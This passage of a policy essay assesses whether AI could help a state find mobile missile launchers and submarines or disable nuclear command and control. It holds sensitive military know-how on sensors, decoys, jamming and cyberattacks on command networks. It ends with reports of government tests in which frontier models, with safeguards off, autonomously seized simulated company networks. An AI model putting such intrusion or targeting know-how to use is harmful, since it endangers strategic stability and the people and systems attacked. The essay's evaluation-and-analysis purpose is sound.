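The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are much more optimistic about the hunter's prospects. They summarised their 2017 research, which also covers weapon accuracy, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", but say that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors are making those forces harder to hide than ever. They expect the strongest states to keep survivable forces and weaker ones with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

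North Korea, whose roads they used to test radar coverage, fits that forecast. It has few roads and few launchers. Radar aircraft can see some way into the country without crossing its border, but they cannot see most of China or Russia from outside.

North Korea's enemies would need nearly as many satellites to watch it continuously as to watch everywhere else at the same latitude. This is because each satellite in Li's model can watch less than 4 per cent of the Earth's surface at a time and spends the rest of its orbit over other places. The country's small size mainly reduces the amount of road each satellite has to scan while it is overhead.

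Terrain also both helps and hinders the search. CSIS, the Washington think tank, describes North Korean missile bases as small sites, often in narrow dead-end valleys, that almost always have underground shelters for the launchers. Searchers need to watch only one road out of such a valley, but its steep sides block radar, and no one can count the launchers while they are underground.

The North Korean case suggests that a superpower might well be able to threaten a few dozen launchers in a small country it has watched for decades, but it doesn't show that a superpower could threaten Russia's launchers in the same way.

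### The American moving-target programme

The United States is now building the kind of system that Li and MacDonald modelled, though mainly for conventional war. It is meant to replace the Joint STARS radar aircraft, which the Air Force has retired. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, began launching a large low-orbit constellation in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* reported nearly 200 satellites in orbit at the time, carrying a mix of communications and imaging equipment. By May 2026 there were hundreds, and Machi's *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* reported that the agency was using them to support sensing and targeting from space.

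Officials have given different dates for moving-target satellites. Everstine, in *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027*, quoted a general who hoped to field the capability that year. In August 2025, a Space Force officer said the first true moving-target satellites would launch within twelve months. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a spokesperson's correction, which gave 2028 for the first dedicated satellites and described the earlier ones as built mainly for other missions. Both 2027 and 2028 could be right if 2027 refers to some use of satellites already in orbit.

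Preparations on the ground are further along. Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reports that the Space Force has set up its first operational unit for the job. It is unclear how many satellites the unit will eventually have. An NRO official said the number depends on the revisit rate required, according to Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*. A gap of several minutes between observations may be tolerable for following tanks in a regional war, but it would greatly increase the number of warheads needed to destroy every nuclear launcher in a country at once.

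### What AI adds to the search

AI helps most clearly by sorting the images that analysts have no time to look at. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes using radar satellites to watch broad areas, optical satellites to identify what the radar detects, and AI to link the two. It reports that combining sources has already cut some intelligence work from days to hours or minutes.

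Identification is hard because launchers are so rare. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 300,000 heavy lorries, and the software mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. Each complete search then flags 300 lorries along with the real launchers, so three-quarters of the targets are false. Adding a second, independent kind of sensor with the same error rate would reduce the false targets to less than one on average. This is the best argument for combining sources, but it fails if the hider can build a decoy that fools both sensors.

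Tracking a launcher requires even greater accuracy. If software checks every five minutes and recognises the right truck 99 per cent of the time, its chance of following that truck for a whole day without a mistake is 0.99^288, or about 6 per cent. It can sometimes find a lost truck again, but it must first detect the loss.

Learning how crews behave might be more useful than either. If software worked out from years of images that a regiment always hides at one of 30 sites, an attacker could target all 30, and that number would not grow with the time since the last sighting. Fuel trucks, guard vehicles and radio habits could all reveal such sites. A country can defend itself by choosing routes and hiding places at random, which costs almost nothing, but soldiers are not very good at being random and the country may not realise that it has a pattern.

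AI cannot supply observations that no sensor made. If no sensor passes overhead for forty minutes, even the best possible program can only estimate where a launcher probably went, and such estimates are of little use to an attacker that needs to destroy every launcher.

### Iraqi and Iranian launchers

Real hunts for mobile missiles have gone worse than the hunters thought at the time. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the American-led coalition mounted a large air effort to stop them. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. The US Air Force's post-war survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any, and concluded that most of the supposed launchers were decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles. Even the Belfer Center brief, which is not especially sceptical, says the coalition had enormous difficulty.

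That failure is in some ways a poor guide to what is possible today, because the coalition had no armed drones and far fewer satellites. It also prompted research into better weapons. Breaking Defense describes one from the late 1990s, a jet-powered missile about a metre long that could search an area by itself for vehicles such as launchers. Such a weapon avoids part of the delay in the table, as long as something can carry it close enough. Some scholars also think that outsiders underrate what the United States secretly learned about finding mobile missiles during the Cold War.

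Israel was in a much better position over Iran in June 2025, when its aircraft and drones operated over the west of the country with little opposition. Within four days, the Israeli military claimed to have destroyed more than 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total. This is the attacker's own count, and similar counts were discredited after 1991, though drone video should make this one more reliable. Iran was still firing missiles on the morning of the ceasefire, eight days after that claim.

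Even if every Israeli claim is correct, the comparison makes a nuclear attacker's task look easier than it is. Firing reveals a launcher's position, and the forces hunting launchers in both wars used launches to find their targets. In a nuclear war, a launcher found this way would already have fired a nuclear missile. Israel could also destroy a third of the force one week and more the next, while a disarming strike requires finding nearly all of it before the first shot.

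### How launchers stay hidden

Fairly crude measures defeat several of the sensors. Netting and tunnels hide a parked truck, and the side hiding it can choose when to move it. Li suggested moving launchers in cloudy weather, on routes chosen to avoid satellites, and keeping the warheads elsewhere until China needed them. A truck that stops disappears from moving-target radar, but an earlier American programme planned to record the point where a vehicle vanished as a hiding place. The tracker would then know where to find a truck that had entered a tunnel with only one entrance. If the tunnel has several exits, or if two trucks go in and an identical pair comes out, the tracker has to guess.

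Disguise may be even more cost-effective than concealment. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile and launcher that would fit inside what looked like a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other such lorries on Soviet roads. The Chinese DF-31 launcher that Li studied is about 18 metres long and weighs nearly 56 tonnes, almost exactly the legal limit for a standard road. Li suspected that China had accepted a smaller missile to bring the launcher down to that weight.

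Decoys work by using up the attacker's warheads. With perfect tracking, an attacker needs four warheads per target, or 400 for 100 launchers. Four convincing decoys per launcher would raise the number of targets to 500 and the warheads needed to 2,000, more than the United States has deployed. The decoys only need to be convincing enough that a commander would not dare ignore them.

Geist argues that AI improves deception as well as detection. Experts had already disagreed about whether AI could find mobile launchers at the RAND workshops that Geist and Lohn drew on in 2018. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could make it possible to track and target a rival's launchers. Another group disagreed. It included a prominent specialist in generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes by trying to fool another. This group thought most machine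 learning was inherently vulnerable to this sort of manipulation.

AI-made decoys look most practical for radio. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce imitation military transmissions that are very hard to tell from real ones, and that a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for each genuine one. For images, researchers have hidden cars from detection software by putting printed patterns on their roofs. Such a pattern may work against one program but not another, and it won't hide a vehicle from radar.

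The hider can also test its camouflage against its own detection software as often as it likes, then keep its best tricks out of peacetime exercises. The attacker would first encounter those tricks in war, when Fetter and Sankaran think there would be no time to learn from mistakes. But a decoy has to look right in radar, heat and radio at the same time, and a single human spy could undermine much of the deception.

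Participants in another of the RAND workshops proposed attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI. Russian mobile missile units already travel with jammers that cover frequencies from 8 to 10 gigahertz, according to Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022). These are mainly meant to confuse the radars of attacking aircraft, but Li assumed that space radar would use the same part of the spectrum. Jamming reveals that something valuable is nearby. But after one hour without coverage, each moving launcher could be anywhere within an area of 1,260 square kilometres, and the attacker would have to start searching again.

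Destroying satellites is a much bigger step, and large constellations are built to tolerate losses, but governments are preparing for it anyway. The Space Force says it has weapons in orbit (Dinner 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*). Wolfe (2026), in *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*, lists disrupting Chinese military satellites as a top priority alongside building American satellites that track moving targets. The United States also has launchers to hide. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether new US Army and Marine Corps missile trucks can survive Chinese surveillance.

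### The part that could arrive as software

A new model could take over the sorting, the identification and the study of crews' habits without a rocket launch or any construction that would warn a rival. It might also give existing satellites new uses. The operators of Canada's RADARSAT-2, launched as an imaging satellite, used new algorithms to show that it could detect cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h. With hundreds of American satellites already in orbit, a similar surprise is more plausible now than when Li or MacDonald wrote. A lead of a few months could matter most here.

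Software can't change when a satellite comes over the horizon, increase the power of its radar, shorten a missile's flight, or steer a warhead that has no means of steering. A state with a sudden advantage in analysis would therefore still need several warheads for each moving launcher, and additional ones for each convincing decoy.

A state searching for a rival's launchers would also struggle to know how well its software worked. Engineers can measure how many known launchers a program finds, but they can't test it on the ones that matter, which are those nobody knows about. If the program finds 96 launchers, the rival might have 96, or it might have 110, 14 of which the program missed.

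## Finding ballistic missile submarines

A mobile launcher is hard to find because nobody watches it all the time. Satellites could watch an entire ocean continuously and still miss a submerged submarine, because very little of what they can measure passes through water. A ballistic missile submarine is about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, yet even other submarines can hardly hear it. In 2009, for example, the British missile submarine *Vanguard* and its French counterpart *Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic.

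### Why the sea hides submarines

Salt water conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves, including radar. Very low frequency radio reaches a few tens of metres down. Only extremely low frequencies go deeper, and Pimpale points out that they carry so little information that a launch order would take hours to send. Russia and China use them only to tell a submarine to come up and listen on another channel. Laser light travels further through salt water than radar does, but water scatters and absorbs it.

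Sound travels much better through seawater, at about 1,500 metres per second, but rarely in a straight line. It moves faster in warm water and at high pressure, and its path bends towards water where it moves more slowly. A submarine just below a warm surface layer can therefore sit in an acoustic shadow a few kilometres from a ship, even if the ship's sonar is working perfectly. In deeper water, the same bending can trap low-frequency sound in a channel that carries it for thousands of kilometres.

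Acoustic conditions also vary a great deal. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) collects measurements from the seas where Chinese and Russian missile submarines probably patrol. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can leave a sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. Noise in the Barents Sea has recently been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping increases. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming oceans will also change how well submarines can hide, because temperature affects how sound travels.

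In the simplest case, sound spreads evenly in all directions and its strength falls with the square of the distance. The range at which a listener can detect a submarine is then proportional to

√(noise the submarine makes × processing gain ÷ background noise)

Processing gain is how much the listener's equipment and software strengthen the signal relative to the noise. A submarine that becomes 100 times quieter can be heard from only a tenth as far away. To double the detection range, a listener must pick out a signal four times fainter. Where layers of water trap the sound, it fades more slowly, so the same improvement adds more range.

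### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but it shows only the direction of a sound, so a hunter has to manoeuvre and take several bearings to work out the distance.

In 2021, Chinese researchers published unusually concrete estimates of how far away American equipment could hear a submarine in the Miyako Strait, and Stefanick reproduces them. The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, and Chinese submarines can reach the Pacific through it.

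| American sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol doesn't need to move fast, so the column for slow submarines matters more. The ranges come from a model of fairly deep water and would be much shorter in the shallow seas nearer China. Even so, a few good seabed arrays could cover much of a strait, though not an ocean.

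Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine, but its range is short. In the Yellow Sea, a sonar operating at 10 kilohertz typically detects a submarine at 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the depth of the equipment. Hull coatings absorb part of the pulse. The submarine's crew can also hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives them time to turn away.

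Navies can partly avoid this problem by putting the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others. A submarine's crew then knows that someone is searching for them but not where the receivers are. Such networks are far easier to build and maintain off a country's own coast than off another's, and the home side has this advantage with nearly every detection method.

### Magnetic sensors, radar and lasers

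A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft have long used this effect to confirm that a sonar contact is a submarine. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, however, and existing sensors detect a submarine at about one kilometre. Some developers claim a range of six kilometres for new quantum magnetometers. That would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive as existing ones, and a decoy with a modest magnetic field could easily fool a sensor that sensitive.

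A submarine's electric field stands out from natural noise only within tens of metres, so it is useful for little besides setting off a mine. Gravity sensors on ships and aircraft resolve features one to ten kilometres across, which is far too coarse to detect a single submarine. Researchers have also tried to detect paint flakes, radioactive traces and heat, but new technology has not improved these methods much, according to the CSIS paper *Non acoustic Sub Detection Primer*.

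Satellite radar cannot penetrate the water, but a moving submarine leaves turbulence and internal waves that can spread upwards and slightly change the texture of the surface. The United States and the Soviet Union both put serious effort into detecting these changes from the 1970s. Radar can pick up the surface waves from a submarine that is shallow and fairly fast. In a Chinese simulation cited by Stefanick, the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar was far away relative to its speed, as a satellite's is. Missile submarines normally patrol slowly and at depth, which would make them harder to detect this way.

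Laser sensors work like radar, sending pulses of light into the water and detecting the reflections. The CSIS paper gives a depth of 200 metres for an American airborne system, which seems high for equipment that the Navy bought to find mines near the surface. China's Guanlan project, which plans to put such a laser on a satellite, attracted attention because its scientists wrote of a step towards a "transparent ocean". Their design paper is about measuring the upper layers of the sea, which doesn't require frequent passes or fine detail.

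Stefanick calculates that a satellite hunting submarines with a laser, moving at 7,000 metres per second, would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to put three of them on a hull ten metres wide. At one joule per pulse, roughly the minimum in a published Chinese model, the laser would need about two kilowatts. It would examine only a thin line of water beneath the satellite's path. Even if the lines could be 100 metres apart, because a submarine is longer than that, one beam would need more than five months over water to cover 10 million square kilometres once, and it would miss boats lying parallel to the lines. Clouds also block the light, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time.

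### Underwater drones

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* advises the US military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track American missile submarines. A small, slow drone is hard to find by sonar, so the submarine might never know it was being tracked. But the drones would first need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar.

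Energy severely limits how far and fast a drone can travel. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that an American drone with a hypothetical hydrogen and oxygen power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h (about twelve days) or 560 kilometres at 19 km/h (little more than one day). Diesel engines can run for longer but are loud. A drone with a small reactor would need as much quieting as a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much.

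Drones could follow a submarine for longer by working in relay. Nobody knows in advance where the submarine will go, so a fresh drone has to be within signalling distance wherever the handover happens. Stefanick assumes a signalling range of 10 kilometres and a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, which would require 100,000 drones on station, plus many more in transit or under repair. At a range of 5 kilometres, it would require 400,000 on station. Factories already build aerial drones by the million, so the number alone doesn't rule out a relay. But the tracking drones would have to stay quiet and keep working far from any port, and a signal loud enough to travel 10 kilometres would probably alert the submarine.

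Existing programmes are far below this scale. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that Boeing's Orca, a very large American underwater drone, is about five years late. Manta Ray, a project of the military research agency DARPA, is expected to be operational in about a decade.

### Detecting a submarine and keeping track of it

A single detection of a submarine becomes outdated, though more slowly than a detection of a truck. A submarine moving at 9 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres after an hour, and almost 150,000 after a day. To destroy a fleet at a chosen moment, an attacker has to know where every boat is at that moment.

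Stefanick gives an example that is deliberately generous to the hunter. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows the boundaries. Two attack submarines search each area at 10 km/h. They detect everything within 10 kilometres on either side, never raise a false alarm, and meet no opposition. They would need 63 days to sweep an area once. Because the target moves, it can slip into water they have already searched, so the chance of having found it after t days is

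P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

After 180 days, the chance of having found a given boat is about 95 per cent, and the chance of having found all five is 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance for all five is only about 10 per cent.

Those are the odds of finding each boat at some point, which is much easier than tracking all of them at once. Suppose the hunters keep contact with a boat for a week on average before losing it and having to search again. They are then tracking each boat about a tenth of the time, and all five together about one moment in 100,000. To have an even chance of tracking all five at a given moment, they would have to keep contact for about fourteen months on average, longer than any patrol. Hunters who lose a boat know roughly where to look, which improves these odds, but false alarms and evasive captains make them worse.

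The practical alternative is to wait outside the port, follow each submarine from the day it leaves, and skip the search altogether.

### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The United States located Soviet ballistic missile submarines for years. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, 2015) reconstructs the effort and concludes that supposedly secure forces were far more vulnerable than most scholars believed.

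The US Navy began laying microphone arrays on the seabed in the 1950s, in a network called SOSUS. The arrays picked up the steady tones of rotating machinery, which carried a long way in the deep sound channel. Early Soviet nuclear submarines were loud. The missiles on the Yankee class, which entered service in the late 1960s, also had a range of only about 2,500 kilometres, so the boats had to cross the Atlantic to threaten American cities. They went through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Navy was listening. An array would give a rough position, a patrol aircraft would narrow it down, and an attack submarine would then trail the boat. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* followed one Yankee for about seven weeks.

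Trailing with passive sonar worked because the American submarines were quieter than their targets and could move faster without being heard. It also took many submarines. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in its two main oceans in 1985, compared with 50 in total in 2022. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the late 1980s, later told interviewers that the Navy could do "a body count" of Soviet missile submarines, in port or at sea, and had an attack submarine trailing each one that sailed.

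The Soviet Union was slow to close the gap. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow from late 1967 until 1985, which are widely thought to have shown the Soviets how easily the Americans could follow their submarines. From the early 1970s, the new Delta class carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could then keep these submarines in bastions, seas protected by its own ships, aircraft and mines. Work on the long-range missile had begun before Walker's first sale, so espionage can't fully explain the change. American submarines followed the Soviet ones into the bastions anyway, and the US Navy said so publicly in its Maritime Strategy of 1986. Making submarines quieter took the Soviets longest. Their Akula class of attack submarines, about as hard to hear as the American submarines of the day, appeared only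 in the mid-1980s, with help from machine tools that Japanese and Norwegian firms had sold illegally.

On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy dates the period of good American tracking roughly from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Soviet Union's recovery time, R, was well over a decade for quieter submarines, even though it had a spy. This is evidence that threatened states don't always adapt quickly. It is weak evidence for a decisive advantage lasting a few months, because the American lead depended on thirty years of arrays, crews and shipbuilding, and the Soviet Union also had about 1,400 missile silos.

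The advantage has since shrunk. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China. Russia's latest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. China's are probably noisier, but a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the Navy to count on finding them once a crisis had begun.

### How submarines and their navies respond

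American submarines rely mainly on quietness and space. They can reach tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean directly from their ports, and they mostly patrol without escorts. Russia and China have noisier boats and worse geography, so they protect theirs in bastions of about 3 million square kilometres each. There, they can use active sonar freely, lay mines controlled from shore, and keep hostile aircraft away.

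A hunter in a bastion is also being hunted, which turns the search into a race. If the defender's sensors would find the hunter at an average rate of a per month, and the hunter would find the missile submarine at a rate of b, the chance that the defender succeeds first is

a ÷ (a + b)

If the defender is twice as fast, the hunter wins the race a third of the time. Against five submarines in separate areas, the hunters would win all five races about once in 250 tries. The defender can become faster just by putting more sensors in the water.

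Navies have long had a way to counter an adversary that follows a missile submarine from port, which Cold War analysts called delousing. The submarine sails past friendly sensors or another friendly submarine, which can detect anything trailing it. This takes little effort because the defender knows exactly where to look. A tracking device secretly fixed to the hull would also be easy to counter, because robots that inspect hulls already exist and any signal strong enough to report the submarine's position could also reveal the device.

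A loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine may be enough of a decoy, especially in shallow water, which filters out the high frequencies that would expose the fake at a distance. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone, Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of over 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works. In *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More*, Clark wants American drones to carry decoys and noisemakers too, and expects the confusion to overwhelm the relatively small anti-submarine forces of Russia and China. A missile submarine, unlike an attack submarine, also only has to hide until it fires. Clark notes in another article that launching weapons can reveal a submarine's position, but by then deterrence has already failed.

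### Better software and new sensors

AI could help find ballistic missile submarines by extracting more information from the sound that existing microphones collect, or by helping to invent and build new equipment.

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), the most recent detailed assessment, found that AI processing of passive sonar was the only technology in the debate that could improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains rather than a revolution. According to a summary published by MIT, quantum and advanced acoustic sensors don't address what limits detection today, and satellites and lasers would need advances well beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

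Software improvements also have limits that more computing power can't remove. A program set to detect weaker signals will also mistake more random noise for submarines, then combine these false alarms into tracks that look just like real ones. Theoretical work from the 1980s showed that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. Neural networks beat older methods at some sonar tasks, particularly when combined with models of ocean physics, but in published tests they also get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. They also need training data, and a navy has far fewer recordings of a rival's quietest submarine than of its own waters.

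Chinese researchers have made a much bolder claim for AI. Aliyeva (2025), in *China doubts artificial intelligence use in submarines*, traces it to a study of a system that makes decisions in real time during a hunt, led by Meng Hao, an engineer at a Chinese helicopter research institute. News reports disagree on the result. Aliyeva reports that a crew's chance of survival falls by up to 5 per cent, while Asia Times reports that submarine survivability falls to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, pointed out that the 5 per cent survivability figure presupposes several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, plenty of data on how the target sounds. An attacker who had all that would already have solved most of the problem without AI.

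The argument that new sensors could expose submarines depends more on the pace of research than on any particular device. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?*, published in 2020, concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s and that countermeasures might not keep up. It assessed the prospects of broad fields of science instead of designing a sensor, so its forecast can allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet name, but sceptics have no mechanism to check. David Stupples, a British electronic warfare specialist cited by the Asia Times, thinks the change could come as early as the mid-2030s.

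Pimpale also thinks no single device would find the submarines. The hope is to combine better sonar processing with magnetic and wake sensors, satellites and drones, so that each makes up for what the others miss. Most of the work would be software or physics simulation, which AI could speed up a great deal. Pimpale's main doubt is about mass production, because much of what factory workers know about building such equipment isn't written in documents that an AI could learn from.

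Combining sensors helps only when at least two of them detect something. The wake, laser return and magnetic signal of a slow, deep submarine in the open ocean may all be too weak to detect. The approach looks more promising in straits and shallow seas, where ranges are shorter and submarines can't dive as deep.

The scenario from Pruet and colleagues, in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster, is an illustration, not a forecast. Pimpale's point about experiments shows why a tenfold speedup would be hard to reach. If a fifth of research time goes into sea trials that AI can't shorten, research can go at most five times faster, however fast the rest becomes. For research to go ten times faster, those trials could take up no more than a tenth of the time. Past progress in sensing also hasn't made submarines steadily easier to find. Stefanick notes that passive detection ranges appear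 to be shrinking despite better sonar, because submarines have become quieter.

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next twenty years and beyond. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Bruce Jones and David Victor, takes a similar view, with the qualification that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now". According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), the paper argues that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven networks of weapons and sensors. Radio carries data across a battlefield in an instant, but underwater data has to travel by cable or slow acoustic signals, or go up to the surface. Public studies can't settle the question, though. A navy that had found a working way to detect submarines would keep it secret, as the US Navy largely did during the Cold War, and Stefanick, who has worked in undersea warfare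 research since 1985, needed the US Defense Department's clearance to publish.

One of Stefanick's arguments also assumes that sensors and software will improve in parallel on both sides, so that each new technique protects submarines at home before it threatens them far away. A large AI lead would break this assumption, because the side without a new technique could not use it to protect its own bastion. The limits on batteries, radio and sound would remain whichever side was ahead.

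A leader a few months ahead would therefore benefit mostly from better software for microphones already in the water. It could train a new model on years of recordings and install it at shore stations without sending out any ships. If the model could detect signals four times fainter, and the same gain were possible on the attack submarines in Stefanick's example, those submarines' detection range would double to 20 kilometres. The chance of finding all five boats within 60 days would rise from about 10 to about 45 per cent. That would help greatly in a long war, but a president would still not know where all five boats were at a given moment.

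Such a gain could still alarm the other side. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that reliable AI tracking of submarines could erode a state's confidence in its deterrent. Russia and China would have the most reason to worry, because their patrol areas are small and close to American allies. American submarines have at least ten times as much ocean to hide in, so by the same calculation, searching for them would take at least ten times as long.

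## Disabling nuclear command and control

An attacker that can't find a submarine might still be able to stop its crew from receiving an order to fire. Hacking could also help the attacker find the submarine. Winter-Levy suggested to 80,000 Hours that AI might hack the systems a navy uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. Command systems are also an attractive target because the same people and equipment pass orders to many weapons. In principle, one attack could stop orders from reaching submarines, silos and mobile launchers that the attacker would otherwise have to find and destroy one at a time.

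### From warning to launch order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study, lists five functions of the American command system: detecting and assessing attacks, adapting war plans, connecting the president with advisers, carrying the president's orders to the forces, and managing those forces from day to day. In a launch on warning, officers judge whether satellite and radar reports are credible, the president chooses a response, headquarters sends a coded order, and crews check that the order is genuine before they launch.

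The command and control system must ensure that nuclear weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise, a requirement planners call the always/never rule. The two demands conflict because each additional route for an order makes the weapons more likely to fire when they should, but also gives an impostor or a malfunction another way to set them off. The United States has sometimes had to strengthen the "never" side. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers felt at times that they were losing control of the nuclear forces, and the government afterwards put coded locks on many of its weapons.

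The nuclear command and control system is highly redundant. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. Orders can travel by cable, satellite and several kinds of radio. If the underground control centres stop responding, an aircraft can send launch orders directly to the missiles in their silos.

The warning system also relies on redundancy. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false reports of a Soviet attack, and American forces went on heightened alert both times. A single fault of this kind is much less likely to cause false reports from satellites and radars at once, so the system requires both.

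Redundancy works much better when the channels are different. Suppose an order can travel by ten independent channels, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all ten is about 35 per cent. If all ten run the same flawed software, one successful attack could disable them together, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Many American components use old analogue technology, which gives the system some of this variety by accident. Hays reports that the digital equipment now replacing them should be faster and more resilient, but brings cyber vulnerabilities that the old equipment didn't have.

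### Blocking, delaying and confusing

To block retaliation entirely, an attacker must keep the launch order from reaching any surviving weapon for as long as that weapon survives. Disabling an entire national command network for an hour by hacking would be extremely difficult, and a submarine crew could still wait for the network to come back. Meanwhile, engineers would be repairing it, and the government could send orders by aircraft or through an ally. Blocking retaliation for weeks would probably also require physically destroying transmitters and headquarters.

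Delaying retaliation is a much more modest aim. Suppose an attacker's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, and the victim needs 20 minutes to detect them, decide and launch. A malfunction that delays the victim by more than 10 minutes would leave its silo missiles in the ground and its bombers on their runways when the warheads land. It would not affect submarines already at sea, so a delay could disarm only a country that relies on launch on warning.

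The attacker could also try to make leaders doubt their warning data. This is probably the easiest aim to achieve and the one whose effects are hardest to control. A president who distrusts the data might wait for better information, as the attacker hopes, or might decide that the malfunction is the start of an attack. Shanahan also worries about the opposite error, that AI will give leaders false confidence in what they see. Nuclear decisions depend on many ordinary military networks and intelligence tools, and a leader may not know which of them used AI. An adversary could also introduce fabricated audio or video of another country's leaders during a crisis.

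### Why a short lead could matter here

Disabling nuclear command and control depends less on new hardware than any other proposed way to defeat retaliation. A cyber operation needs a capable model, computers to run it on and a way into the network. F in the formula for the window could therefore be a few months or less if the attacker already has access.

R is very hard to estimate. A defender might fix a flaw within days of discovering it, but might not discover it for years. The attacker could also lose access for unrelated reasons, such as a scheduled equipment change. A government that has found a way in therefore has some reason to use it early, which is a dangerous incentive when nuclear weapons are involved.

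Gaining access may still take as long as before. If attackers can reach an isolated network only through a technician or a supplier, a better model doesn't help them recruit that person any faster. A commentary from RUSI, the London defence think tank, predicts that once attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage will shift to niche skills, operations that combine software with physical equipment, and insiders.

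### What AI models can do in cyber tests

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

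AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network represents a company doing sensitive research, and its designers did not plant any route for an attacker to find. AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken control of the target systems without human help in every run they completed. The run counts below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

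| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The models had only a goal and had to work out how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

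The conditions favoured the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off and that no human or AI defenders were responding to intrusions, although automated protection was running on the machines. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and a misconfigured router gave the models more direct access to protected machines than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

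AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, used real software and hardware and found more limited success. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated elite, the top category.

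For the argument about months, the most important result is that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while the next generation of models always did. A threshold whose timing matters requires this sort of abrupt jump, and the result shows that one can happen, at least on a network of this kind.

### From a simulated company to a nuclear network

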